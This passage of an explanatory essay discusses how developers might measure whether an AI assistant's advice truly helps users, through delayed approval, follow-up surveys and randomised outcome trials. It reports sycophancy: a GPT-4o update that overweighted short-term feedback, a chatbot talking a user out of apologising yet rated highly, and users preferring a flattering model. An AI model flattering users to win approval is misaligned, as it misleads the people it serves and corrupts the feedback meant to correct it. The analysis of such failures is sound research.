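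For those, developers can ask people again later. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, far fewer buyers had regrets when the assistant was tuned on approval given after the simulated purchase, which suggests that asking later can help a great deal. OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

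A follow-up survey works best when the user finds out what went wrong. Someone who buys a television without the feature they needed will notice when it arrives. But if a chatbot talks a user out of apologising to a friend, the user may blame the friend for years and rate the advice highly in every survey. Repeat use is no better as a measure, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were keener to return to the flattering model. The friend's opinion would be informative, but a survey of users wouldn't include it.

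The most direct approach is a randomised trial of the outcome itself. A developer could randomly give half the tenants one model and the rest another, then count how many in each group got their deposits back. Forgetful landlords would be about equally common in both groups, so their effect would largely cancel out. If the better model raised the share of returned deposits from 50% to 55%, the trial would need about 3,100 tenants in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would take months, and by then the developer might have replaced both models. The developer would also have to decide whether to count a returned deposit as a success when the landlord had a good reason to keep it.
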